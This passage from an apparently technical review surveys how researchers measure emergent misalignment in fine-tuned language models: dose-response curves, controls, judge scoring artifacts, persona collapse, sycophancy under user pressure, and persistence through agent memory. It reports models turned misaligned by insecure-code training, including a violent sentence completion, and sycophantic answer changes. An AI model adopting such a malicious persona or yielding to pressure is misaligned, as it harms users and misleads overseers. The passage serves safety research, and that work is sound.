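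Researchers can compare runs with different settings by their loss on the training task, which measures how much the model has learned from the data. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose roughly logarithmically as this loss fell. For one model, trained on risky financial advice, they also varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss was also better aligned. The largest gap in alignment among these pairs shrank as they scored more answers, which suggests that the schedule itself made little difference. But in some of their runs the loss dropped quickly and then flattened, so later doses could not be told apart by their loss. The safest practice is to record the examples, batch size, learning rate and loss at every measurement, and to check whether the curve keeps its shape when the unit of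 dose changes.

### Doses and checkpoints

Each additional example tends to matter less than the one before, so it makes sense to space the doses by equal ratios, such as 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 6,400. The interval around the onset then needs a second, finer set of doses. A curve can easily miss the onset, as Schreiber and Goldstein found when they tried to draw one for GPT-4o. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so they split the training data into pieces and trained on them in sequence. Small pieces produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition, so the two gave up looking for the right size.

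With an open model, the experimenter can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, and get the whole curve from one run. But most training schedules lower the learning rate as they go. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first quarter of the steps accounts for 44% of the total movement the schedule allows. A checkpoint after 1,000 of 4,000 examples was therefore trained differently from a model whose training was planned to end at 1,000. Training a separate model for each dose avoids this problem but takes much more compute. A reasonable compromise is to use checkpoints for the curve and confirm the doses on either side of the onset with separate runs.

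### Seeds, controls and separate scores

Each dose needs several runs with different random seeds. The seed affects things like the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models.

The experiment also needs a control model, trained on the same amount of harmless data in the same form and measured at every dose. Fine-tuning can lower alignment even when the data are harmless. When Costa and Vicente trained the model Qwen3-235B on secure code, its alignment score fell from 93 to 82 out of 100. Training on insecure code lowered it to 61. If they had compared the insecure-code model only with the original, they could have attributed the whole 32-point drop to the bad examples, although about a third of it also occurred without them.

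A matched control may still be too ordinary. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmless conversations that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. Afterwards, 5.9% of its coherent answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. Training on 200 accurate answers with a scatological theme gave 4.5%. An earlier study that they cite found about 4% after training on insecure code. At rates this low, the strangeness of the training data may be enough to explain the result. A second control with odd but harmless data would help to rule that out.

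Finally, the narrow task and the broad behaviour need separate scores. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on the narrow task as

task progress = (S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S_final) × 100%,

where S is the security of the code the model writes at a given checkpoint, S₀ is its security before training, and S_final is its security at the end. Progress is 100% at the end of every run by definition. A score of 100% at an early checkpoint means that the code was already as insecure as it was going to get, even if the model could have learned the task better with more training.

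### Twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein applied most of this procedure to twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds for all but one of the models. To measure alignment, they had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions from 0 to 10. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described tracking the person down and shooting them.

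A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than its secure-code copy. Only two of the twelve models met this standard with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed differences of 3.06 and 4.42 points, and Qwen3-235B showed differences of 1.02 and 1.21. Three other models met it with only one seed. Larger models tended to show larger differences, with a correlation of 0.67, but this figure depends heavily on a few very large models and includes GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

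For the seven runs with a significant difference, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the two copies did not yet differ significantly. The table gives that checkpoint as a step and as an approximate number of examples.

| Model and seed | Last safe step | Examples by then | Task progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 1,000 | 100% |
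| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 3,100 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 3,600 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 4,100 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 4,600 | 99% |

On average, the models had done 93% of their task learning before the misalignment became detectable. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run with seed 100, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining, and that a developer can usually avoid it by stopping training early.

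The onset came late compared with when the models learned the task, but not always late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed after about a fifth of its examples. The method also tends to make onsets look late, because the test misses small differences between a model and its control. Suppose it can detect a difference of half a point, and the difference grows in a straight line over 40 steps. A model that ends 4 points worse than its control will reach that limit at step 5, and one that ends 1 point worse will reach it at step 20, even though neither has a threshold. This could account for part of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Dating the onset from the last checkpoint without a significant difference adds to the bias, since one chance result late in training is enough to move the onset later.

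By contrast, all twelve models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the same test, and none had a safe checkpoint later than step 4. By then they had made, on average, only 39% of their progress, measured this time by training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice is much closer than code to test sentences about harm and safety. Some of the apparent broad misalignment after medical training may therefore just have been the narrow behavior the models were trained on.

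### What a late onset means for each hypothesis

A late onset is a problem for the simplest account of a latent persona. If the model learned to write insecure code by adopting a malicious character, its code and its character should have changed together, but in DeepSeek-V3.1 the code changed first. A defender of the account can reply that every example is evidence for both a narrow habit of writing bad code and a malicious character, and that the habit was more probable at the start. But once the habit predicts the training examples well, further examples do little to favour the malicious character over it. The defender then has to add that the character explains something in the examples that the habit doesn't, or that training favours broad solutions for some other reason.

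The change may also begin well before it shows in the answers, in the slow, hidden build-up that the belief formula describes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calculated how the very first training step would change a model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, comparing insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The step on plain insecure code raised the preference more on 69% of 75 groups of questions, by about 7% of the effect the two kinds of data shared. The size of this first push also predicted how far each group had moved 375 steps later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because some questions are easy for any training to move. The finished insecure-code models gave no more misaligned answers than the teaching-material models, so the calculation shows early movement but not that it leads to a new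 character.

If the weakened-restraint hypothesis is right, the base model should become misaligned before the finished assistant. Neither the insecure-code runs nor the medical runs settle whether it does. In the insecure-code runs, the finished DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after step 8 with both seeds, while DeepSeek-V3.1-Base did so with only one of its two seeds, after step 36. The medical runs fit the hypothesis better. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was misaligned from the first checkpoint and its assistant only after step 3, and Qwen3-30B-Base became misaligned after step 1 and its assistant after step 4. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the assistant became misaligned before the base model.

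In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, models that were better aligned at the start seem to lose more alignment under any fine-tuning, and insecure code adds roughly the same further harm to all of them. Starting alignment had a correlation of −0.60 with the change in alignment during training on insecure code, but only −0.15 with the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code copies. Taken alone, the first correlation would support the idea that training weakens a restraint that well-aligned models have more of. The second largely removes that support.

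If training creates a new link to an old persona, the measured onset of misalignment depends on which questions the experimenter asks, because misalignment may appear much earlier when the prompt contains a cue. A new disposition could also appear late and suddenly, since teaching can produce thresholds. Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation, that training first solves the task and then affects related behaviour, fits creation at least as well as unmasking.

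Their data contain better evidence against a single persona switching on. They also gave the models TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods. Truthfulness worsened significantly in 13 runs and sentence completions in 7, but only 5 of the 15 runs with either problem had both. The decline in truthfulness also tracked how well the models learned the task, with an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.07 for the completions. If one malicious persona had taken over, lying and cruelty should have appeared together more often.

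### Looking for a transition in the weights

A curve of the model's answers shows a jump only if the questions and scoring can detect it. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues also looked for the jump inside the model. They studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Some had a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest kind, which consists of two vectors (lists of numbers) for each part of the model it modifies. One vector detects a pattern in the model's activity, and the other sets the direction of the adapter's change in response.

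With so few numbers to follow, it is possible to see when training changes course. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the calculation. If vₜ is one of the vectors at step t, the measure is

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ),

the cosine of the angle between the path just before step t and the path just after it. The result is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line, 0 when it turns at a right angle, and +1 when it doubles back.

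Turner and colleagues found that their models learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. They called this a phase transition, the physics term for abrupt changes such as freezing. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the transition appeared in both behaviour and weights, and in several model families and sizes. Rao and colleagues later saw a spike in the same measure at about step 200, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers.

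Even a transition that replicated well would not show whether training had found an existing persona or started to build a new disposition. The tiny adapter may also exaggerate the rotation, because it can represent only one direction at a time. It has to rotate that direction to learn something new, whereas a larger adapter could add a second direction and keep the first.

Arnold and Lörch, also in 2025, divided the change in a model's outputs during fine-tuning into aspects such as style, persona and alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in that study and was the last aspect to get worse. In their own checkpoints, alignment also got worse last, but the decline began earlier, on average about halfway through training. If 97% of the change is unrelated to alignment, a sudden shift in a general measure, such as how much the new answers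 differ from the old ones, probably reflects a change of style.

### Scoring that turns a slope into a jump

Most studies of emergent misalignment count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. This cut-off can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose the average score falls steadily from 90 to 10 as the dose rises, and answers scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers counted as misaligned then rises almost entirely in the second half of the decline. It is only 2% when the average has fallen halfway, to 50, but reaches 16% at an average of 40, 50% at 30, and 84% at 20.

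Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Their main example is arithmetic, where an answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all L of them right with probability

p^L.

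If a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right, raising its chance of getting each token right from 0.8 to 0.9 raises its success rate from 1% to 12%, and raising that chance to 0.99 brings the success rate to 82%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of accepting only fully correct answers, the GPT-3 family's sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth. Adding more test questions had a similar effect, because small models that had seemed unable to do the sums occasionally got them right. More than 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

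The judge also distorts the measurements. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that its judge used only about ten different values, so the rate of misalignment depended largely on how often the judge gave one particular score. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and rules, including whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Some judges also rarely give scores in the middle of the scale. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same 100 completions to two judges, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 81% of them as 0 or 10, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge like GPT-4.1-mini would make a gradual change look more abrupt, even in a plot of average scores.

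One remedy is to avoid the judge and use the model's own probabilities. The persona-subspace study prepared a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length to each question and calculated

M = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer).

M varies continuously, so it can show a change long before any misaligned answer appears. But irrelevant changes can also move it easily, which makes the control model even more important. Fine-tuning on a mixture of bad data from four domains raised M's first term by 128 units, while fine-tuning on harmless data of the same amount and variety raised it by 115. When the two models answered freely, the judge counted 27% of the first model's answers as misaligned and 1% of the second's. Relying only on the probabilities of the misaligned answers, without a control, would have made the harmless training look almost as bad.

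Continuous scores do not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked two sets of multiple-choice questions through pretraining. Performance began to rise at a certain level of training loss, whether it was measured by the share of correct choices, the probability of the correct choice or a squared error. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of thousands of models in which none of twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. The only safe course is to plot the judged rate alongside M and the average score. A jump that appears only in the judged rate probably comes from the cut-off.

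### Averaging that turns jumps into a slope

Averaging over questions causes the opposite error. Suppose a test has four questions, and the rate of misaligned answers jumps from 0% to 40% at a different threshold for each one.

| Examples | Question A | Question B | Question C | Question D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
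| 2,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The average rises by 10 points each time the dose doubles, which gives a straight line when dose is plotted on a logarithmic axis. An investigator who saw only that line might conclude that training had built up the behaviour gradually.

The effect of the same training can differ widely between questions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o models, training on insecure code instead of secure code lowered the alignment score by 32 points out of 100 on a question about the model's wish, but by only 2 points on a user's complaint about her husband. Averaging over questions can also hide how the response to each one changes with dose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then tested each model with instructions that mentioned coding. Averaged over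 questions and three seeds, the rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On individual questions, misaligned answers sometimes appeared abruptly beyond a certain share, and sometimes peaked at an intermediate share and then declined.

A decline at higher doses doesn't fit any simple version of either explanation, because more evidence for a persona should not make it less likely, and more teaching should not remove what the model has learned. One possible reason is that a heavier dose makes the model answer in code or otherwise stop responding coherently. Researchers can plot the existing data separately for each question, but each question then needs enough answers of its own. With 50 answers per question, a true rate of 40% can easily be measured as anything from 26% to 54%.

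### Runs that split into two groups

Averaging over seeds can hide jumps in the same way, and using too few seeds can create them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last part of a small language model to random values and retrained it on different mixtures of news articles and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because the model had not learned to answer in the required form. At more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about as well as guessing or better. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the level of guessing, with few in between.

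Someone who trained one model per mixture would therefore have seen a sudden jump, at 10% or at the next dose up, depending on luck. The chance that a run would succeed changed with the dose. In a related experiment with addition, Zhao and colleagues found that this chance rose gradually as models grew larger, even where a typical run's performance seemed to jump. The runs also split into two groups under a continuous score, so this effect differs from the one Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

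These were capabilities in small models, but the same arithmetic applies to dispositions. If 30% of runs at a given dose turn a model misaligned, an experiment with two seeds has a 49% chance of producing no misaligned runs, a 42% chance of producing one and a 9% chance of producing two. The three models that Schreiber and Goldstein found misaligned with only one seed could reflect this kind of variation, or they could be cases near the threshold of significance. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the cut-off with its other seed, with a p-value of 0.051 and a difference of nearly a full point. Two seeds are too few to distinguish these possibilities. With ten seeds, the chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 30% of runs would be only 3%, and it would begin to become clear whether the results form one group or two.

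A split shows that the same data can lead to two stable outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the misaligned outcome is an old persona or a new disposition.

### Breakdown mistaken for a new character

A rising curve may also reflect what Costa and Vicente call persona-model collapse. A model damaged in this way could give harmful answers without having adopted a malicious character, because its representation of how the Assistant should reply has become less distinct.

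Researchers usually guard against breakdown by counting only coherent answers, but this filter can distort the curve. When the persona-subspace study injected the persona's pattern of activity into an untrained model, misaligned answers rose with the strength of the injection to 45%, and almost all were coherent. At the next strength, the measured rate fell because the model produced so much nonsense that few answers could count, though 87% of those that did were misaligned. The apparent peak therefore came from the scoring rule. Plotting coherence beside the misalignment rate makes such a peak easy to recognize.

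Fine-tuning can also reduce coherence without bad data. In Costa and Vicente's tests, Qwen3-235B scored 99 out of 100 for coherence before fine-tuning, 46 after fine-tuning on secure code, and 51 after insecure code. In this model, the incoherence came from the fine-tuning itself and cannot explain why the insecure-code version was less aligned than its control. GPT-4o, by contrast, still scored 96 after insecure code, even though its answers in character had become much less stable, so a coherence score alone would not have revealed the damage.

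Costa and Vicente measured that stability by asking a model the same question ten times in the same role. Averaged over four model families, stability fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss is a general effect of fine-tuning. The answers that varied did so more widely after insecure code. Between half and three quarters of them, depending on the model, varied by two points or more on the six-point scale, whereas about two thirds of those after secure code varied by only one point. GPT-4o made no errors in 300 attempts at a simple task, finding a number in a table and replying with it, so it could still follow instructions.

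They also found signs of collapse inside Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 different personas to play and measured how many independent directions in its internal activity distinguished them. At the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop 7 percentage points greater than after training on secure code. Moving every persona the same distance towards a darker character would not have changed the number, so the result is evidence of more than a uniform shift in character. However, the experiment had only one training run for each kind of data, and the difference was small in most other layers.

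Another comparison bears directly on the latent-persona hypothesis. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to the importance of care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly every moral concern highly, so these models had not become any of the toxic characters the originals were asked to play. All of these measurements come from finished models, and Costa and Vicente suggest repeating them at checkpoints during training. Plotting the blurring of personas alongside misaligned answers would show which begins first.

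## Stopping the exposure and looking for hysteresis

The dose-response curves described so far show how behaviour changes as exposure rises from none to a great deal. The test for hysteresis is to measure the behaviour again as the dose comes down and compare the two curves. What happens after the exposure stops depends mainly on whether anything is present that could restore the old behaviour, so an unmasked persona will not necessarily retreat, nor a newly created disposition stay.

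### The loop and two ways to measure it

An iron nail becomes more magnetic as the magnetic field around it gets stronger. When the field falls back to zero, the nail keeps some of its magnetism. On a plot of magnetism against field strength, the curve for the falling field is therefore above the curve for the rising field, and the two form a loop.

For a language model, the dose corresponds to the field and the rate of the behaviour to the magnetism. The dose has to be something that can go down, such as the share of bad examples in the current training data, rather than the total number the model has ever seen, which can only rise. Suppose an experimenter trains a model continuously, raising the share of bad examples in steps and then lowering it.

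| Share of bad examples | Misaligned answers, dose rising | Misaligned answers, dose falling | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 6 |
| 25% | 2% | 18% | 16 |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| 75% | 35% | 39% | 4 |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

One measure of hysteresis is the area between the curves. If hᵢ is the difference at dose dᵢ, the area is approximately

A = Σᵢ ½(hᵢ + hᵢ₊₁)(dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ).

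With the dose running from 0 to 1, the area here is 10.75, so the rate is on average about 11 points higher on the way down. The other measure is the gap that remains at the end:

G = rate after recovery − rate in a model that never had the exposure.

The table suggests a gap of 6 points, but its starting value comes from the model before any of this training. A fairer comparison is with a control, a copy of the original model trained for just as long on harmless data. If the control gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, the gap is only 4 points.

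A loop can have a large area but no gap if the model responds slowly and eventually returns all the way. To separate this delay from a lasting change, the experimenter can repeat the loop and hold each dose for longer. Any part of the area that disappears was due to delay.

### What remains when the exposure ends

If the exposure consisted only of conversation, the model's weights have not changed, so deleting the whole context restores the old behaviour. This would happen whether the conversation had brought out a persona from pretraining or had spent a hundred turns describing a character nobody had thought of before, so the recovery cannot show whether the disposition was latent.

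A model with fixed weights therefore can't show hysteresis if its whole context counts as part of the present conditions. It can show hysteresis only if "present conditions" means just the latest message and the earlier conversation counts as the past. Studies of hysteresis in conversation use this looser definition.

When fine-tuning stops, the weights stay the same, and answering questions doesn't change them. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o would give misaligned answers at the same rate a year later, whether its training had selected an existing persona or built a new one. Persistence after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the training created the disposition.

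Stopping the exposure is informative only if some process could restore the old behaviour. Continued training on ordinary data could do this, since it keeps changing the weights. So could memory turnover, in which an agent's new notes gradually replace the old ones. An investigator can then check whether the new behaviour fades as fast as expected from that process.

This requires some evidence that a restoring process exists. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for one in long conversations, where a model tends to drift away from the user's original goal. They measured the drift D at each turn as the statistical distance between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, and fitted

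change in D by the next turn = a + bD.

A negative b means large drifts tend to shrink, and the drift should settle around −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B this level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the experimenters inserted reminders of the goal. However, noise can also produce a negative b. If D fluctuated at random around a fixed value, a lower reading would usually follow a high one, and the fitted b would be about −1. Deliberately pushing the behaviour well away from its usual level and watching how it returns is a safer test.

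### Taking back pressure in a conversation

The most thorough study of withdrawal within a conversation is *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026). It concerns sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says even when it is false. Shnaidman tested seven open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, giving 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

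For every question, Shnaidman picked a wrong answer at random in advance. A simulated user then argued for it in three messages, starting with a tentative suggestion and ending with the claim that it was definitely correct. The model answered after each message. A recovery step followed, and the experimenter measured

gap = p(wrong answer after recovery) − p(wrong answer in a clean context),

where the clean context contains only the question.

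On TruthfulQA, the pressure raised the probability that the smallest Qwen model gave to the chosen wrong answer from 17% in a clean context to 90% after the last message. When the user then asked it to reset and ignore the earlier preference, the probability fell only to 67%, still 50 points above its clean-context level. The model now got 85% of the questions it had answered correctly in a clean context wrong. The gap after such a request averaged 30 points across all 14 combinations, but it varied widely. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model it was 1 point on TruthfulQA and 26 on MMLU-Pro, and for Llama on TruthfulQA it was slightly negative.

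Shnaidman counted a combination as restored if its average gap was within 2.5 points of zero and four other measures, including accuracy, were close to their clean values.

| Recovery step | What stays in the context | Combinations restored |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a reset | Whole history | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | Whole history | 2 of 14 |
| A system instruction warns against unsupported claims | Whole history | 2 of 14 |
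| The user tells the model to verify the answer internally | Whole history | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | The summary | 11 of 14 |
| A restatement of the task replaces the history | The restatement | 12 of 14 |
| Truncation removes everything before the last request | The request to reset | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion removes the history | Only the question | 14 of 14 |

Deletion was bound to score perfectly, because the prompt it leaves is identical to the clean context's prompt. Shnaidman therefore treats deletion as a reference point, not a practical remedy. Truncation adds only a request to reset, so its result shows that this request does little by itself. The summary and the restatement never mention which answer the user had argued for, so their few failures must come from the wording of the new text, not from any trace of the pressure.

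The four steps that kept the history are more informative, because nothing guaranteed their outcome. A retraction does not remove the earlier messages, and the model still uses them to compute its answer. *Lost with a Map* (2026) showed this kind of influence directly in eight models, using dialogues in which a detail was stated and later changed. When the experimenters blocked the models' access to the places where the detail's values had appeared, accuracy fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference.

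In five combinations with large gaps, Shnaidman also removed the pressure step by step. The gap was 46 points with the full history, 41 without the most insistent message, 28 with only the tentative suggestion left, and zero with no pressure. The tentative suggestion alone ("I think the answer might be") accounted for 60% of the gap, even though the user later twice asked the model to ignore it. These figures form a dose-response curve. With fixed weights, the curve has to be the same whether pressure is added or removed, because building a conversation up to one message and cutting it back to that message produce the same context.

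Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- A neutral history of the same length left a gap of −1 point, so length alone was not responsible.
- When the user argued for the correct answer instead, the models gave that answer a probability of 76% after the reset.
- The gap was still 23 points for wrong answers that had started with a probability near zero, so it did not depend on the answer being plausible.
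- In the smallest Qwen model, shuffling the option letters showed that the model followed the text of the wrong answer and chose its old letter only about as often as chance.

In a further, less clear-cut control, a neutral remark that some people mention the wrong answer left a gap of 17 points, more than half the gap after pressure. Quoting the claim and adding that it was not evidence left a gap of 5 points. Shnaidman rightly concludes that mentioning the answer cannot account for the whole effect. But the user applying pressure named the answer three times and the neutral remark named it only once, so some of the difference may come from repetition. The history also contained the model's own earlier answers, so the experiment cannot separate deference to the user from consistency with those answers.

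In a final condition, Shnaidman kept the whole history but added trusted evidence for the correct answer. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 37% after an ordinary reset. The average gap became −6 points, meaning the models favoured the wrong answer less than they had in a clean context. The evidence had therefore outweighed the pressure without restoring the original state. A recovery test that checked only whether the bad behaviour had stopped would miss this difference.

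### How long a behaviour carries over

Where the history stays, its influence may still fade as the conversation moves on. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how much a behaviour in one turn predicts the same behaviour in the next. They ran simulated conversations with three open models and recorded whether each answer contained a factual error (a hallucination), a refusal or sycophancy. Their measure is

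T = P(behaviour | behaviour in the previous turn) + P(no behaviour | none in the previous turn).

If the previous turn makes no difference, T is 1. T minus 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is when it occurred in the previous turn than when it didn't. In one set of risky questions, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after an answer, so T was 1.59. T averaged 1.31 across all the datasets.

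However, the questions in these conversations were sorted by similarity. A model that refuses one question about explosives will probably refuse the next one too, even if it has no access to the first. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, T fell to 1.06 on average. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic, but the same drop would occur if much of the apparent carry-over came from the similarity of the questions.

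They addressed this by keeping the question the same and varying what the model had done just before it. The last column of the table is the sum of the two probabilities they report for this check.

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
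| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Every value in the last column is above 1, which is evidence that the previous turn has a real influence. But most of the carry-over in refusals is gone. The check used only Llama-3.1-8B and a selected set of questions, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had values between 0.99 and 1.40 on sorted questions about facts and sycophancy.

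The measure also gives a rough estimate of how long to wait before calling a behaviour persistent. If each turn depended only on the one before it, a turn's influence would shrink to (T − 1)ᵗ after t turns. With T at 1.59, the behaviour would be 59 percentage points more likely after one turn, 35 after two and 7 after five. With T at 1.17, the influence would fall below 1 point after three turns. The actual decay is somewhat slower, since Simhi and colleagues found a small extra influence from two and three turns back.

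They also looked for a cause inside the models and found that the more sharply a model's internal activity differed between turns with and without a behaviour, the more the behaviour carried over (correlation 0.78). Shuffling the questions nearly eliminated the carry-over but left this internal difference almost unchanged, so a sharply distinct internal state is not enough to make a behaviour persist.

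### Memories that outlast the conversation

An agent that stores notes can carry an exposure into later conversations without any change to its weights. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested the effect of restoring such an agent's instructions while leaving its memory alone. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent that gives few caveats, then gave the agent a series of requests from users who wanted quick answers. The agent chose which interactions to store. Finally, Tallam restored the original description.

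GPT-4.1 rated the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas, such as what to do about a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 out of 7 with the original description, 7.0 with the edited one, and 5.4 after the original description returned alongside the stored memories. The hysteresis ratio was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68,

so about two thirds of the change survived. Tallam calls this preliminary evidence, since it comes from one model family and a few hand-made tasks. There is also a problem with the content of the memories. One user had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that had kept its original description throughout might have stored the same preference and become just as decisive. Without that control, the ratio could reflect nothing more than an agent remembering what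 its users want.

A follow-up pilot used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks, three seeds and 240 responses. It replaced the judge with two measures of how far each response was from the original agent's response to the same task. The hysteresis ratios were 0.78 and 0.80 when measured by similarity of meaning, and 0.92 and 0.95 when measured by the number of characters one would have to change.

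Tallam warns that these high ratios may mislead. Response length distorts the character count, because the original GPT-4o-mini agent averaged 1,580 characters and the restored one 575. More seriously, any change to the context may alter a response, whatever its content. The pilot had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory, so it could not separate a residue of the edit from a general effect of extra text. Tallam notes that such a condition would show almost no difference by construction, since the model would receive exactly the original input. A planned larger study therefore also includes an agent with irrelevant filler text of the same length.

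A further difficulty is that the pilot's memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that the experimenter had written beforehand and used in every run, so the edit could not have left a trace in them. The restored agent received the original description and these 50 memories, which is also what it would have received if nobody had ever edited its description. The pilot therefore measured the effect of the memories, not a lasting effect of the edit. In the first experiment, the edit could have left a trace in the memories, because the agent decided what to store while the edited description was in force.

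Software around the model can produce a loop even without notes. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026), a program kept an agent's "mood" as three numbers and described it to the model at each turn. The program updated the mood from the tone of the conversation, with an adjustable amount of inertia. Over a script of 25 turns, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured the area between the decline in mood and its recovery:

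| Version of the agent | Area | Runs in which the mood became positive again |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0, by construction | 0 of 5 |
| Stored mood, no inertia | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Moderate inertia | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| High inertia | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

Every row used the same language model, and the experimenter set the size of the loop by choosing a number in the program. Subaharan matched the decline and the recovery by turn rather than by how hostile the user was, so part of each loop's area may come from the script.

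Memory turnover should eventually remove this kind of influence, unless the agent keeps renewing it. The belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues can illustrate how an agent might do so. Suppose an agent holds 50 notes, each note in a malicious persona's voice counts as one example of that persona, and the persona starts with b = −6 and α = 0.5. New notes replace randomly chosen old ones, and the agent writes them in the persona's voice as often as it adopts the persona.

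If each example has a strength of γ = 1, the persona eventually disappears. Even when all 50 notes are in its voice, the agent adopts it only 74% of the time, so the persona becomes less common as new notes replace old ones. If γ = 1.5, there are two stable outcomes. An agent that starts with more than about nine malicious notes tends to produce more of them until nearly all 50 are malicious, while one that starts with fewer tends to lose them. A short exposure could then have a permanent effect, even though the persona was latent from the start and the weights never changed. In such a system, persistence through a complete turnover of memory would be real hysteresis, but it would not be evidence that the exposure had created a new disposition.

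### Two training paths to the same setting

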